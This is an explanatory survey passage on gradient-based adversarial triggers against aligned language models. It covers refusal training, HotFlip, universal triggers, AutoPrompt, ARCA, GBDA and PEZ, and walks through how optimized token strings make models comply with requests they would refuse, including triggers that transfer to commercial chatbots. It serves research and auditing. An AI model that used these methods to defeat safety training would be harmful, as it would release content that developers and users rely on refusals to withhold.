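# Gradient-learned token triggers and surrogate-model attacks on aligned language models

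## Background: language models, refusals and adversarial inputs

A learned trigger is a short string of text, generated by an optimization program, that changes a language model's behavior when added to its input. The string is often an unreadable sequence of word fragments and punctuation. Most recent work aims such triggers at aligned models. In this literature, "aligned" means only that developers have trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A successful trigger makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

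The term "universal adversarial triggers" goes back to Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), who looked for strings that would force a chosen prediction when attached to any input from a dataset, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Such attacks drew wide attention when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that strings learned on small open models also worked on public chatbots, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They had shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Until then, people had mostly written such attacks by hand, one contrived scenario at a time, whereas a program can generate them using only computing time.

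### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is usually split into several; "tokenizer", for instance, may be split into "token" and "izer". Each entry has a number, but the numbering is arbitrary, so tokens 4,017 and 4,018 need not be related.

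Because the number assigned to each token carries no meaning, the model does not calculate with it directly. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else. In a toy vocabulary of "cat", "dog", "sat" and "the", the token "sat" is (0, 0, 1, 0). The model multiplies this vector by a table with one row per token, which picks out the third row. That row is the token's embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers adjusted during training, and the rest of the network works on embeddings. Writing the table lookup as a multiplication makes the model's output a smooth function of the one-hot vector's entries, so anyone who has the model can calculate derivatives with respect to those entries.

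Given the tokens so far, written $x_{1:n}$, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one, $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with all the earlier ones in place:

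$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

An attacker who wants a particular reply, the target reply, can measure how close the model is to giving it. The usual measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target reply. A lower loss means a more probable target reply. Because the reply's probability is a product of per-token probabilities, the loss is a sum with one term per token.

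Suppose the target reply consists of three tokens, "Sure", "here" and "is", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8. The reply has probability 0.004, and the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 5.52. The first token contributes 4.61 of this. If a change to the input raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.2 and leaves the other two unchanged, the reply's probability rises to 0.08 and the loss falls to 2.53.

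Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. In the example, the average is 5.52 divided by 3, or 1.84, so the perplexity is 6.3. This means the model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it had faced 6.3 equally likely tokens. After the change, the perplexity is 2.3. Perplexity is defined for any text, including user input. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity under a good language model, and a random jumble of tokens has a very high one.

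In a chatbot, the user's message is only part of the input. The application usually places the developer's standing instructions before it, separates messages with special tokens, and ends the input with a marker that opens the model's turn. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, point out that an attacker can write anything inside the user's message but cannot change the earlier conversation or the special tokens, including those immediately before the reply. A trigger at the end of the user's message is called a suffix, and even a suffix is separated from the reply by the marker.

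### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text to maximize the probability it assigns to each next token. This stage does not teach the model to refuse. The resulting base model continues a text as similar texts tend to continue, so it may well answer a harmful question. Refusal comes from a second stage, in which developers further adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) using a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

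The simpler method is supervised fine-tuning. The developers collect prompts paired with good answers and adjust the weights to make each answer more probable given its prompt. Xiao and Zhu (2025) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that the training loss covers only the tokens of the answer. This loss is the negative log probability of the answer. An attacker calculates the same quantity for a chosen reply, but changes the text instead of the weights.

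To teach refusal this way, developers include harmful prompts paired with refusals. For the chat model in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote prompts they thought might draw out unsafe behaviour, then wrote the safe answer the model should give. A few thousand of these demonstrations were enough for the team to move on to other methods. Refusals can be a small share of the mixture; *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 5% of the examples were enough for safe responses to most toxic prompts. The rest of the mixture has to be ordinary helpful answers. When Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models on refusals alone, three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two did so within thirty.

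*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as imitation. The training data shows what to write, without worse alternatives for comparison. Preference optimization adds that comparison by training on prompts with two answers each, one marked as better. For a harmful prompt, the better answer is typically a refusal and the worse one complies.

The older form of preference optimization is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and people say which they prefer. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$, using the loss

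$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above its rival. In the last step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Meta's team trained two reward models for *Llama 2*, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single network might struggle with two aims that sometimes conflict.

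Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model and the reinforcement learning can both go. Their method, DPO, applies a single loss to the language model itself:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the new model is kept close to the old one. Each fraction is the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since training began. The loss falls as the preferred answer's fraction grows relative to the other's, and its gradient pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the other's down. DPO specifically targets the compliant answer, whereas supervised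 fine-tuning makes all other answers less probable only because probabilities must add up to one. DPO can also guard against excessive refusal. In one version of their preference data, Zbib and colleagues paired harmless prompts with a helpful answer as the preferred one and a refusal as the other.

All of these methods shift probabilities, but none reduces any probability to zero, because softmax, the function that turns the network's final scores into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability. After refusal training, an affirmative opening to a harmful request is improbable, and its exact probability depends on every token of the input. Developers can only train on the inputs they have. Meta's annotators tried misspellings, metaphors, role play, false premises and languages other than English, all of which a person would think of. Carlini and colleagues argue that the alignment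 methods of the time were unlikely to remove the risk because they did not specifically account for inputs constructed by an optimizer.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and access

Research on such inputs began with images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a neural network go wrong. In the classic case it is a picture with a change so small that a person does not notice it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by searching for the ones that most increased the network's error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) then gave a recipe that takes one step:

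$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the network's error on picture $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ contains one number per pixel value, whose sign shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the error. The recipe changes every value by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises the error. The picture still looks like a panda to a person, but the network gives it another label.

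Jailbreaks are the counterpart of adversarial examples for aligned models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define them in *Position* as adversarial text inputs that get past a language model's safeguards and produce harmful content. Early jailbreaks were a kind of social engineering. Carlini and colleagues recall users who told ChatGPT that they were researchers and needed test cases of what a language model should not say. A learned trigger serves the same purpose as these jailbreaks but is made using the method behind adversarial examples.

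An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate gradients. Anyone can do this for a model whose weights are public. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, as is normal for users of a commercial chatbot. Rando and colleagues complain that such a system may also change without notice, so an experiment on it may be impossible to repeat.

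Learning a trigger from gradients requires white-box access, and someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals in other ways, such as fine-tuning the model again. Triggers are still useful for two reasons. First, a trigger is only text, so an attacker can learn it on an open model and then paste it into a closed one, where it may or may not work. Second, researchers can use adversarial inputs to measure how an aligned model behaves in the worst case. Carlini and colleagues used them mainly for this purpose, with no particular attacker in mind, so it made no difference whether an attacker would have had an easier method.

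### Why text is harder to alter than an image

Gradient-based attacks on images rely on small changes to pixel values. Computers store pixel brightness in whole numbers, commonly from 0 to 255, but the steps are fine enough that researchers can treat the scale as continuous. A typical limit in the image literature lets each value change by at most 8 steps. Any combination of changes within the limit still produces a valid image, and because the changes are small, the gradient at the starting point is a fair guide to their effect.

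Tokens cannot be changed by small amounts. There is no token one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". The embeddings of the two words are points in a continuous space, but an optimizer that takes a small step from one of them will almost always land at a point that matches no token, which a user cannot type. The smallest possible change to the text is to replace one token with another. That can be a long jump in the embedding space, and a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the point where it was calculated. Wallace and colleagues give this as the reason attack methods from computer vision do not carry over directly.

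Exhaustive search is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different twenty-token triggers. About 640,000 triggers differ from a given one in a single position, and comparing even these exactly would require running the model on each. Much of the technical work on learned triggers is about getting useful guidance from gradients when tokens can't be changed in small steps.

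### Why the trigger can be nonsense

Attacking an aligned model is in one respect easier than attacking a classifier, because an attack on a classifier must leave the correct answer unchanged. If someone alters a picture of a cat until it shows a dog and the network answers "dog", the network has made no mistake. Image researchers therefore limit the size of the change, as a rough proxy for whether the picture still looks the same. The same constraint applies to text classifiers. When Wallace and colleagues searched for words that would change a model's classification of a film review from negative to positive, they excluded words that express sentiment, since adding "amazing" to a negative review changes what the review says.

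A classifier's correct output depends on its input, whereas a model that refuses should never produce harmful output, whatever text came before it, as Rando and colleagues put the contrast. The attacker can therefore add any text, since there is no correct label to preserve. The harmful request has to stay intact for the answer to be useful, but the tokens around it can be gibberish. The attack also doesn't need to be inconspicuous when the attacker is the user. Carlini and colleagues distinguish this case from one in which a third party hides instructions in, for example, an email that someone else's assistant will process, where stricter limits might apply.

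This freedom makes attacks and defences harder to compare. Image researchers can compare them on equal terms by limiting the change to each pixel to 8 steps out of 255, but Rando and colleagues see no equally meaningful limit for jailbreaks. It is also unclear which inputs should count as jailbreaks. If a prompt asks the model to repeat a harmful passage supplied by the user, a model that complies will produce harmful text, but this reveals no new weakness.

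## Using gradients to choose replacement tokens

Each step of a trigger search requires choosing a position and a new token to put there, and running the model on every possible swap would take too long. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of all these swaps from a single gradient. The estimate takes little compute but is often wrong, and much of the later work compensates for its errors.

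### One gradient for every swap

Suppose token $a$ stands at position $i$ and the optimizer is considering token $b$. The swap moves the 1 in the one-hot vector from $a$'s place to $b$'s, so the change to the input is a vector with −1 for $a$, +1 for $b$ and 0 for every other token. To a first approximation, the change in the loss $L$ is the dot product of the gradient with this vector, which leaves only two entries of the gradient:

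$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Here $x_i^{(b)}$ is the entry for token $b$ at position $i$. One forward pass gives the loss, and one backward pass gives its derivatives for every token at every position, so each swap can then be scored with one subtraction.

Many later papers write the same estimate using embeddings. Since the embedding is the one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, the chain rule makes the gradient entry for token $b$ equal to the dot product of $b$'s embedding, $e_b$, with the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position:

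$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_a} L$$

This form makes it easier to see that the estimate assumes the slope at the current token's embedding stays the same all the way to the candidate's. The embedding and one-hot versions give exactly the same number, although *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that language models handle abnormally, presents the embedding version as more accurate.

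The estimate is still used, including for defense. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a model's written reasoning to look for the token replacements that would most harm another model trained on that text without permission.

### HotFlip on news articles and film reviews

Ebrahimi and colleagues built HotFlip to fool text classifiers, so they looked for the swap with the largest estimated increase in the loss on the correct label. An attacker who wants a specific reply looks instead for the largest estimated decrease in the loss on that reply. The main model they attacked read text one character at a time, so the "tokens" were single letters and symbols. HotFlip could also insert or delete a character, which they treated as a series of swaps that shift the rest of the word by one place.

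HotFlip combines several edits using beam search, which keeps a number of partly edited versions of the text at each step instead of only the best one. It recalculates the gradient for each version after each edit and adds up the estimated gains. The number of forward and backward passes grows with the number of versions kept and the number of edits. An exact search would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

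The team tested HotFlip on AG's News, a collection of news articles in four classes (World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology). The attack used a beam width of 10 and could change up to 10% of an article's characters, but could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when only wrong answers with at least 0.9 confidence counted. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P was enough to change the classifier's label for an article about Soweto's hundredth birthday from World to Science/Technology. The edits hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

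Because the estimate is so fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could also use adversarial training, generating attacks while training a classifier and adding them to its training data. This cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and slightly reduced the error rate on unaltered articles, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on random character changes lowered the success rate only to 95.63%, and adding noise to the embeddings, which corresponds to no real text, lowered it to 87.43%. The researchers considered the remaining error too high and attributed it mainly to using a weaker attack in training than in testing. To save time, they made all the swaps in the training attack at once after a single backward pass, but used beam search for the test attack.

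HotFlip produced far fewer attacks on a word-level classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. To keep each review's correct label unchanged, the team allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and it did not replace common function words. The team found 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the test reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one of them, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a negative review fooled the classifier. The team attributed the low yield to these strict rules, none of which has to hold for a trigger attached to a harmful request.

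### How far off the estimate can be

A toy example shows how the estimate fails. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the loss is $(x-1)^2 + y^2$. The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0), so the estimated change in loss for any candidate is −2 times its $x$ value.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
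|---|---|---|---|
| B | (3, 0) | −6 | +3 |
| C | (1, 0.5) | −2 | −0.75 |
| D | (−1, 0) | +2 | +3 |

The loss falls as $x$ rises from 0, reaches its minimum at $x = 1$, and then climbs again. B is well past the minimum, so choosing it would raise the loss from 1 to 4, even though the estimate ranks it first. For this loss, the error of the estimate is exactly the squared distance between the two embeddings: 9 for B, 1.25 for C and 1 for D.

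The usual remedy is to use the estimate only to shortlist candidates. If the optimizer then runs the model on those candidates and compares their true losses, it picks C, which lowers the loss to 0.25. With a real vocabulary, the shortlist might contain a hundred tokens out of tens of thousands, so the exact check remains feasible.

Su, Nakov and Cardie measured the gradient estimate's error in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), using a dense retriever, a model that finds documents for a search query by comparing vectors that represent whole texts. They optimized passages that the retriever would return for many different queries. The estimate ranked the best token swap first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. An optimizer that tests only the top ten would miss the best swap about 42% of the time, though it might still find a good one.

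The gradient estimate was also noisy when Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested it on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They were looking for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the model, not prompts that produce a particular reply. For 50 such features, they drew candidate swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the estimate ranked highest and recorded which ones helped. Within this group, a high-ranked swap was hardly more likely to help than a low-ranked one, but the high ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement because they contained some exceptionally good swaps. The estimate also missed many useful tokens. When the team drew candidates from the model's own predictions instead, some of the swaps that helped, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, had very poor gradient rankings.

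Neither experiment used a chat model with a target reply, so the percentages may well differ in that setting. Both results are still a reason to check many candidates exactly. *GlitchMiner* considers only tokens close to the current one, where the slope is most reliable. In the toy example this would rule out B, but it would also rule out any distant token that happened to be good.

A model's gradients can also be made misleading on purpose. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes using HotFlip to explain predictions, since the swap with the largest effect points to a token the prediction depends on. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) attacked this use by altering a sentiment classifier so that its gradients drew attention to the first word of the input. This slowed HotFlip down but did not stop it. HotFlip could change the original classifier's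 answer with one swap in 31.7% of cases. For the altered classifier, a similar share, 31.4%, took two swaps, because HotFlip typically used the first one on the opening word.

### Triggers that work on any input

HotFlip finds a new set of edits for each text. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) calls such changes sample-dependent, as opposed to universal changes, which stay the same for every text. Wallace and colleagues made universality part of the objective. They looked for a trigger $t$ that minimizes the average loss over inputs $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{X}$:

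$$\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}} \big[ L(\tilde{y}, f(t; x)) \big]$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the prediction that the attacker wants, and $f(t; x)$ is the model's output when the trigger precedes the input. Since the objective is an average, a universal trigger may fail on some inputs. The attacker learns the trigger on one set of texts and measures its success on another. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) also gives a slightly different definition, which Behjati and colleagues proposed in parallel work: a sequence of words that significantly lowers a classifier's accuracy when added to any sentence. This definition does not require any particular wrong answer from the classifier.

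Universal triggers are more worrying than edits to a single text because an attacker only has to find the trigger once. Anyone can then paste it into an input, even without access to the model's weights or knowledge of how the search works.

The search begins with a placeholder such as "the the the", attached to a batch of inputs. The program averages the gradient over the batch and uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist perhaps 20 tokens for each position. It then goes through the positions from left to right, measures the true loss of the shortlisted swaps on the batch, and uses beam search to keep the best few versions of the trigger. It repeats this with new batches until the trigger stops improving. Checking more candidates per position greatly improved the results on a sentiment classifier. Keeping several versions made little difference there but helped a lot on question answering.

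When a model's tokens are pieces of words, the model may receive a different input from the one the optimizer evaluated. If the optimizer puts "to" next to "ken", for example, the tokenizer may encode the resulting text as the single token "token". Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by converting the trigger to text and tokenizing it again after every replacement. They found that the problem rarely mattered for triggers of three to six tokens.

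Adding a three-word trigger to the start of positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A different trigger reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers reduced accuracy further. On positive reviews, accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

Wallace and colleagues attacked models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They used the averaged gradients of two models to choose a single word to put in front of the second sentence. On pairs where the first sentence implied the second, the word reduced one model's accuracy from 89.49% to 0.03% and caused the other to label 99.43% of the pairs as contradictions. The attack was much less effective on pairs that really were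 contradictions, where the five best words lowered accuracy by an average of 8 points for one model and 18 for the other. The researchers attributed this difference, and much of the triggers' success, to known biases in the dataset.

SQuAD is a reading comprehension dataset in which a model answers a question by selecting part of a passage. For each type of question, Wallace and colleagues chose a target answer, such as "new york" for questions beginning with "where". They put this answer in the trigger, optimized only the tokens around it, and added the trigger to the start of every passage. An attack counted as a success only if the model's answer matched the target exactly. The table shows how often this happened with the target answer alone, with the learned tokens around it, and with a new target answer between the same learned tokens.

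| Question type | Answer alone | With learned tokens | New answer, same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 13.8% | 48.3% | 40.8% |
| When | 28.6% | 44.0% | 45.3% |
| Where | 16.9% | 46.7% | 49.2% |
| Why | 0.6% | 31.6% | 44.5% |

The learned tokens accounted for most of the attack's success. They also worked with false answers they weren't optimized for, so an attacker could change the answer without running the search again.

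The last target was GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text it receives. A fluent model adapts to the user's words, so a trigger can't make it write one exact passage after every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore optimized for a type of content. They wrote thirty racist statements and searched for a trigger that made such statements more probable. At first they also averaged over different user inputs, but leaving the inputs out gave similar results. The search produced a nonsensical string of six tokens. When Wallace and colleagues gave the smallest version of GPT-2 only this string as input, they judged 63 of the 100 texts it generated explicitly racist. One of the tokens named a racial group, but that word alone led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 texts.

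This experiment most resembles the later attacks on chat models because the attacker wanted generated text rather than a label. But GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse, so the trigger only had to make racist text more likely.

### AutoPrompt and the search at one position

A similar search can help a model give correct answers. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) studied what BERT and RoBERTa had learned during their initial training. Both are masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks in text. One way to test whether such a model can recognize sentiment is to add "this movie was ____." to a film review and see whether the model gives "fantastic" or "terrible" the higher probability. But the result depends heavily on the prompt's wording, so a model may do badly even if it has the relevant knowledge.

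AutoPrompt learns the wording. It places several trigger tokens between the input and the blank, uses the same ones for every input, and adjusts them to make the correct answer as probable as possible. These tokens are a universal trigger with the right answer as its target. Each step has three parts:

1. Choose one trigger position and calculate the gradient there on a batch of labelled examples.
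2. Score every token in the vocabulary with the gradient estimate, and keep the top $k$. In the experiments $k$ was between 10 and 100.
3. Run the model with each of these $k$ tokens on a second batch, and keep the version that gives the correct answers the highest probability.

Scoring the whole vocabulary takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, and the exact check takes $k$ more forward passes. Wallace and colleagues had already used exact checks in their beam search. AutoPrompt keeps a single trigger instead of a beam and updates it one position at a time. It evaluates the current trigger on held-out examples after each step and returns the trigger that performed best on them.

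With a learned prompt, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. BERT's accuracy rose more, from 63.2% to 82.3%. Shin and colleagues also tested BERT's knowledge of facts, such as which instrument a musician plays. With learned prompts, BERT ranked the correct answer first 43.3% of the time, compared with 31.1% for handwritten prompts and 34.1% for the best single prompts from an earlier automatic method. The researchers excluded proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training data, so that the optimizer could not put common answers in the prompt.

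The learned prompts were mostly ungrammatical, and Shin and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting them as a drawback. The search also needs labelled examples, and when one label is much more common than the others, it may find a prompt that just favors that label. On two further datasets, about paraphrase and implication, neither handwritten nor learned prompts did much better than chance. Shin and colleagues also call the method "sometimes brittle", because a greedy search accepts the best swap at each step and doesn't evaluate sequences of swaps.

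Searching one position at a time may also waste checks. Su and colleagues note that a search that picks positions at random, as their baseline did, can return to a position it has already tried and repeat the same checks. They compared testing 150 candidates at one position in a thirty-token passage with testing the best five at each of the thirty positions, which takes the same 150 exact checks. Testing five at every position raised the attack success rate on the ANCE retriever by 15.24 points, to 80.92%, on questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

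### ARCA and the search for prompt and output together

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, wanted developers to be able to find a model's failures before releasing it. An auditor often knows what kind of failure to look for, but not the exact words. For example, the auditor might want to know whether any French prompt leads to an English continuation. The team therefore searched for the prompt $x$ and the output $o$ at the same time. A score $\phi(x, o)$ measures how well the pair fits the description, and the model must actually produce $o$ from $x$ under greedy decoding. This last condition has no useful gradient, so the team replaced it with the output's log probability:

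$$\max_{x,\,o} \; \phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. If the probability of the whole output exceeds 0.5, each of its tokens must also have a probability above 0.5. No other token can then be more probable at any step, so greedy decoding is certain to produce $o$. In practice, greedy decoding often produced $o$ at much lower probabilities.

The ARCA algorithm changes one token at a time, in the prompt or in the output. Replacing an output token changes how probable the later tokens are, and the new token also has its own probability given the earlier text. HotFlip's gradient estimate covers only the effect on later tokens, so the gradient of the log probability is zero for the last output token. A single forward pass gives the exact probability of every token at the position being changed, and ARCA adds this value to the gradient estimate.

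ARCA also calculates the gradient differently. HotFlip measures the slope only at the current token. ARCA puts $k$ randomly chosen tokens $v_1, \dots, v_k$ into the position in turn, measures the slope at each, and averages:

$$\tilde{s}(v) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} e_v^\top \nabla_{e_{v_j}} s(v_j)$$

where $s(v_j)$ is the part of the objective that needs estimating, with $v_j$ in place. The team used 32 random tokens, whose gradients the program can calculate together in one batch. They conjectured that averaging reduces noise and describes the objective better at a distance from the current token. In the toy example, averaging the gradients at all four tokens gives (−0.5, 0.25). B's estimated improvement shrinks from 6 to 1.5, which is closer to the truth, but B still ranks first. The exact check is therefore still necessary, and ARCA performs it on the 32 best candidates.

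To test the optimizer, the team fixed the output and searched only for the prompt. The outputs were toxic comments of one to three tokens, and the prompt could not share any tokens with them. Some outputs may be impossible to obtain from any prompt, so the team also calculated success rates over only the outputs that at least one run of any method had produced. On this measure, for three-token outputs from GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29%, and GBDA, which optimizes in a continuous space, 4%. With the output fixed, the exact probability term makes no difference to the ranking, so Jones and colleagues attribute ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt to the averaged gradients. Across all three-token outputs, though, every method failed more often than it succeeded.

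ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt was larger when the optimizer had to find the output as well as the prompt. In a search for harmless-looking prompts with toxic continuations, ARCA found examples reliably and AutoPrompt found none. The team scored toxicity word by word in this search because, when the objective used a neural toxicity classifier, the optimizer had returned text that the classifier rated as toxic but that wasn't.

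The models in these audits, GPT-2 and GPT-J, had no refusal training. The earlier methods weren't originally designed to attack models that refuse, either. HotFlip targeted classifiers, the 2019 triggers targeted classifiers, question-answering models and GPT-2, and AutoPrompt was meant for studying the knowledge stored in masked language models. An aligned model proved harder to attack. When Zou and colleagues later tried AutoPrompt on one, the model produced the exact target text in only 25% of cases.

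## Continuous relaxations and the first failures on aligned models

HotFlip, AutoPrompt and ARCA always work on a trigger made of real tokens and use the gradient only to rank possible swaps. A continuous relaxation instead lets each position of the trigger hold a point in a continuous space, usually a mixture of tokens, during the search. Gradient descent adjusts all the positions at once in small steps, and the program converts each point to a single token at the end. The small steps avoid the long jumps that make HotFlip's estimate unreliable, but the converted trigger may work much less well than the mixtures did.

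### Mixtures of tokens and the conversion gap

A mixture is a list of weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. No weight is negative, and they add up to 1. A one-hot vector is the special case in which one token has all the weight. Multiplying the weights $\pi_j$ by the embedding table gives a weighted average of the tokens' embeddings,

$$e(\pi) = \sum_j \pi_j \, e_j$$

and the rest of the network can process this average as if it were the embedding of a token. A user can't type it, though.

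Suppose there are only two tokens, A at (0, 1) and B at (0, −1), and the loss is $x^2 + y^2$. A mixture with weight $w$ on A lies at $(0, 2w-1)$, so its loss is $(2w-1)^2$. The equal mixture lies at the origin and has a loss of 0, but A and B each have a loss of 1. Gradient descent moves towards the equal mixture from any starting point, and once there, it gives no basis for choosing one token over the other. Converting the mixture to either token raises the loss from 0 to 1, and this increase is called the conversion gap.

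Real models show the same effect. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found that the loss rose sharply when they converted optimized mixtures to tokens, because most of the mixtures were spread over many tokens, far from any one-hot vector. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack that needs only one optimized embedding. This embedding was often farther from the tokens that replaced it than the attack could tolerate, and optimizing for tolerance to random noise did not solve the problem. In an extreme case, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, found embeddings that overcame a model's refusal but converted back to exactly the original request.

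### GBDA: learning a distribution over texts

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA). GBDA learns a probability for every token at every position, from which a program can sample any number of texts. It stores a table of scores with one row per position and one column per token, and softmax turns each row into probabilities. The optimizer adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss of the sampled texts.

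Drawing a token is an all-or-nothing choice, so it has no useful derivative with respect to the scores. One way to make the draw is to add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and pick the token with the highest total. The Gumbel-softmax trick keeps the random numbers but replaces the final choice with a softmax:

$$\tilde{\pi}_j = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\theta_v + g_v)/T\big)}$$

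Here $\theta_j$ is the score of token $j$, $g_j$ is its random number, and $T$ is the temperature. The result is a mixture of tokens that changes smoothly with the scores. At a lower temperature, the mixture is closer to a single token, so its loss is closer to that token's true loss. Suppose the totals $\theta_j + g_j$ for A and B are 1.2 and 0.7. At a temperature of 1, the mixture is 62% A and 38% B, and its loss in the toy example is 0.06. At 0.1, it is 99.3% A, and its loss is 0.97, close to A's true loss of 1.

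GBDA draws a batch of such mixtures at each step, averages their losses and uses the gradient to adjust the scores. After optimization, it draws real texts from the learned probabilities and tests them one at a time. Some fail even when the optimization went well, because it minimized only an approximation. Guo and colleagues drew up to 100 texts for each input and stopped at the first one that fooled the model.

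They were attacking classifiers, so they added penalties for unnatural wording and for changes in meaning. The attack reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier on AG's News from 95.1% to 2.5%, and reduced accuracy to below 10% in almost all their combinations of model and dataset. The search started from the original text, with most of the weight on its tokens, and only had to change a label, whereas an attack on an aligned model has to make a specific reply likely.

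### PEZ: real gradients, continuous memory

In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) wanted to learn useful prompts, such as a short text that makes an image generator reproduce the content of a given picture. Their method, PEZ, optimizes embeddings directly, without mixture weights. The simplest way to do this is to let the embeddings move freely and convert them to the nearest tokens at the end, but earlier research had found that the conversion badly damaged prompts that had worked well.

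Another option is to convert after every step, but then the search can get stuck. In the toy example, suppose the prompt is at A and a gradient step moves it from (0, 1) to (0, 0.7). The nearest token is still A, so conversion moves it back to (0, 1), and the same thing happens on the next step.

PEZ avoids this by keeping a continuous copy of the prompt. Each step has three parts:

1. Find the real token nearest to each embedding in the continuous copy.
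2. Run the model on these real tokens and calculate the gradient there.
3. Apply the gradient to the continuous copy, leaving it unconverted.

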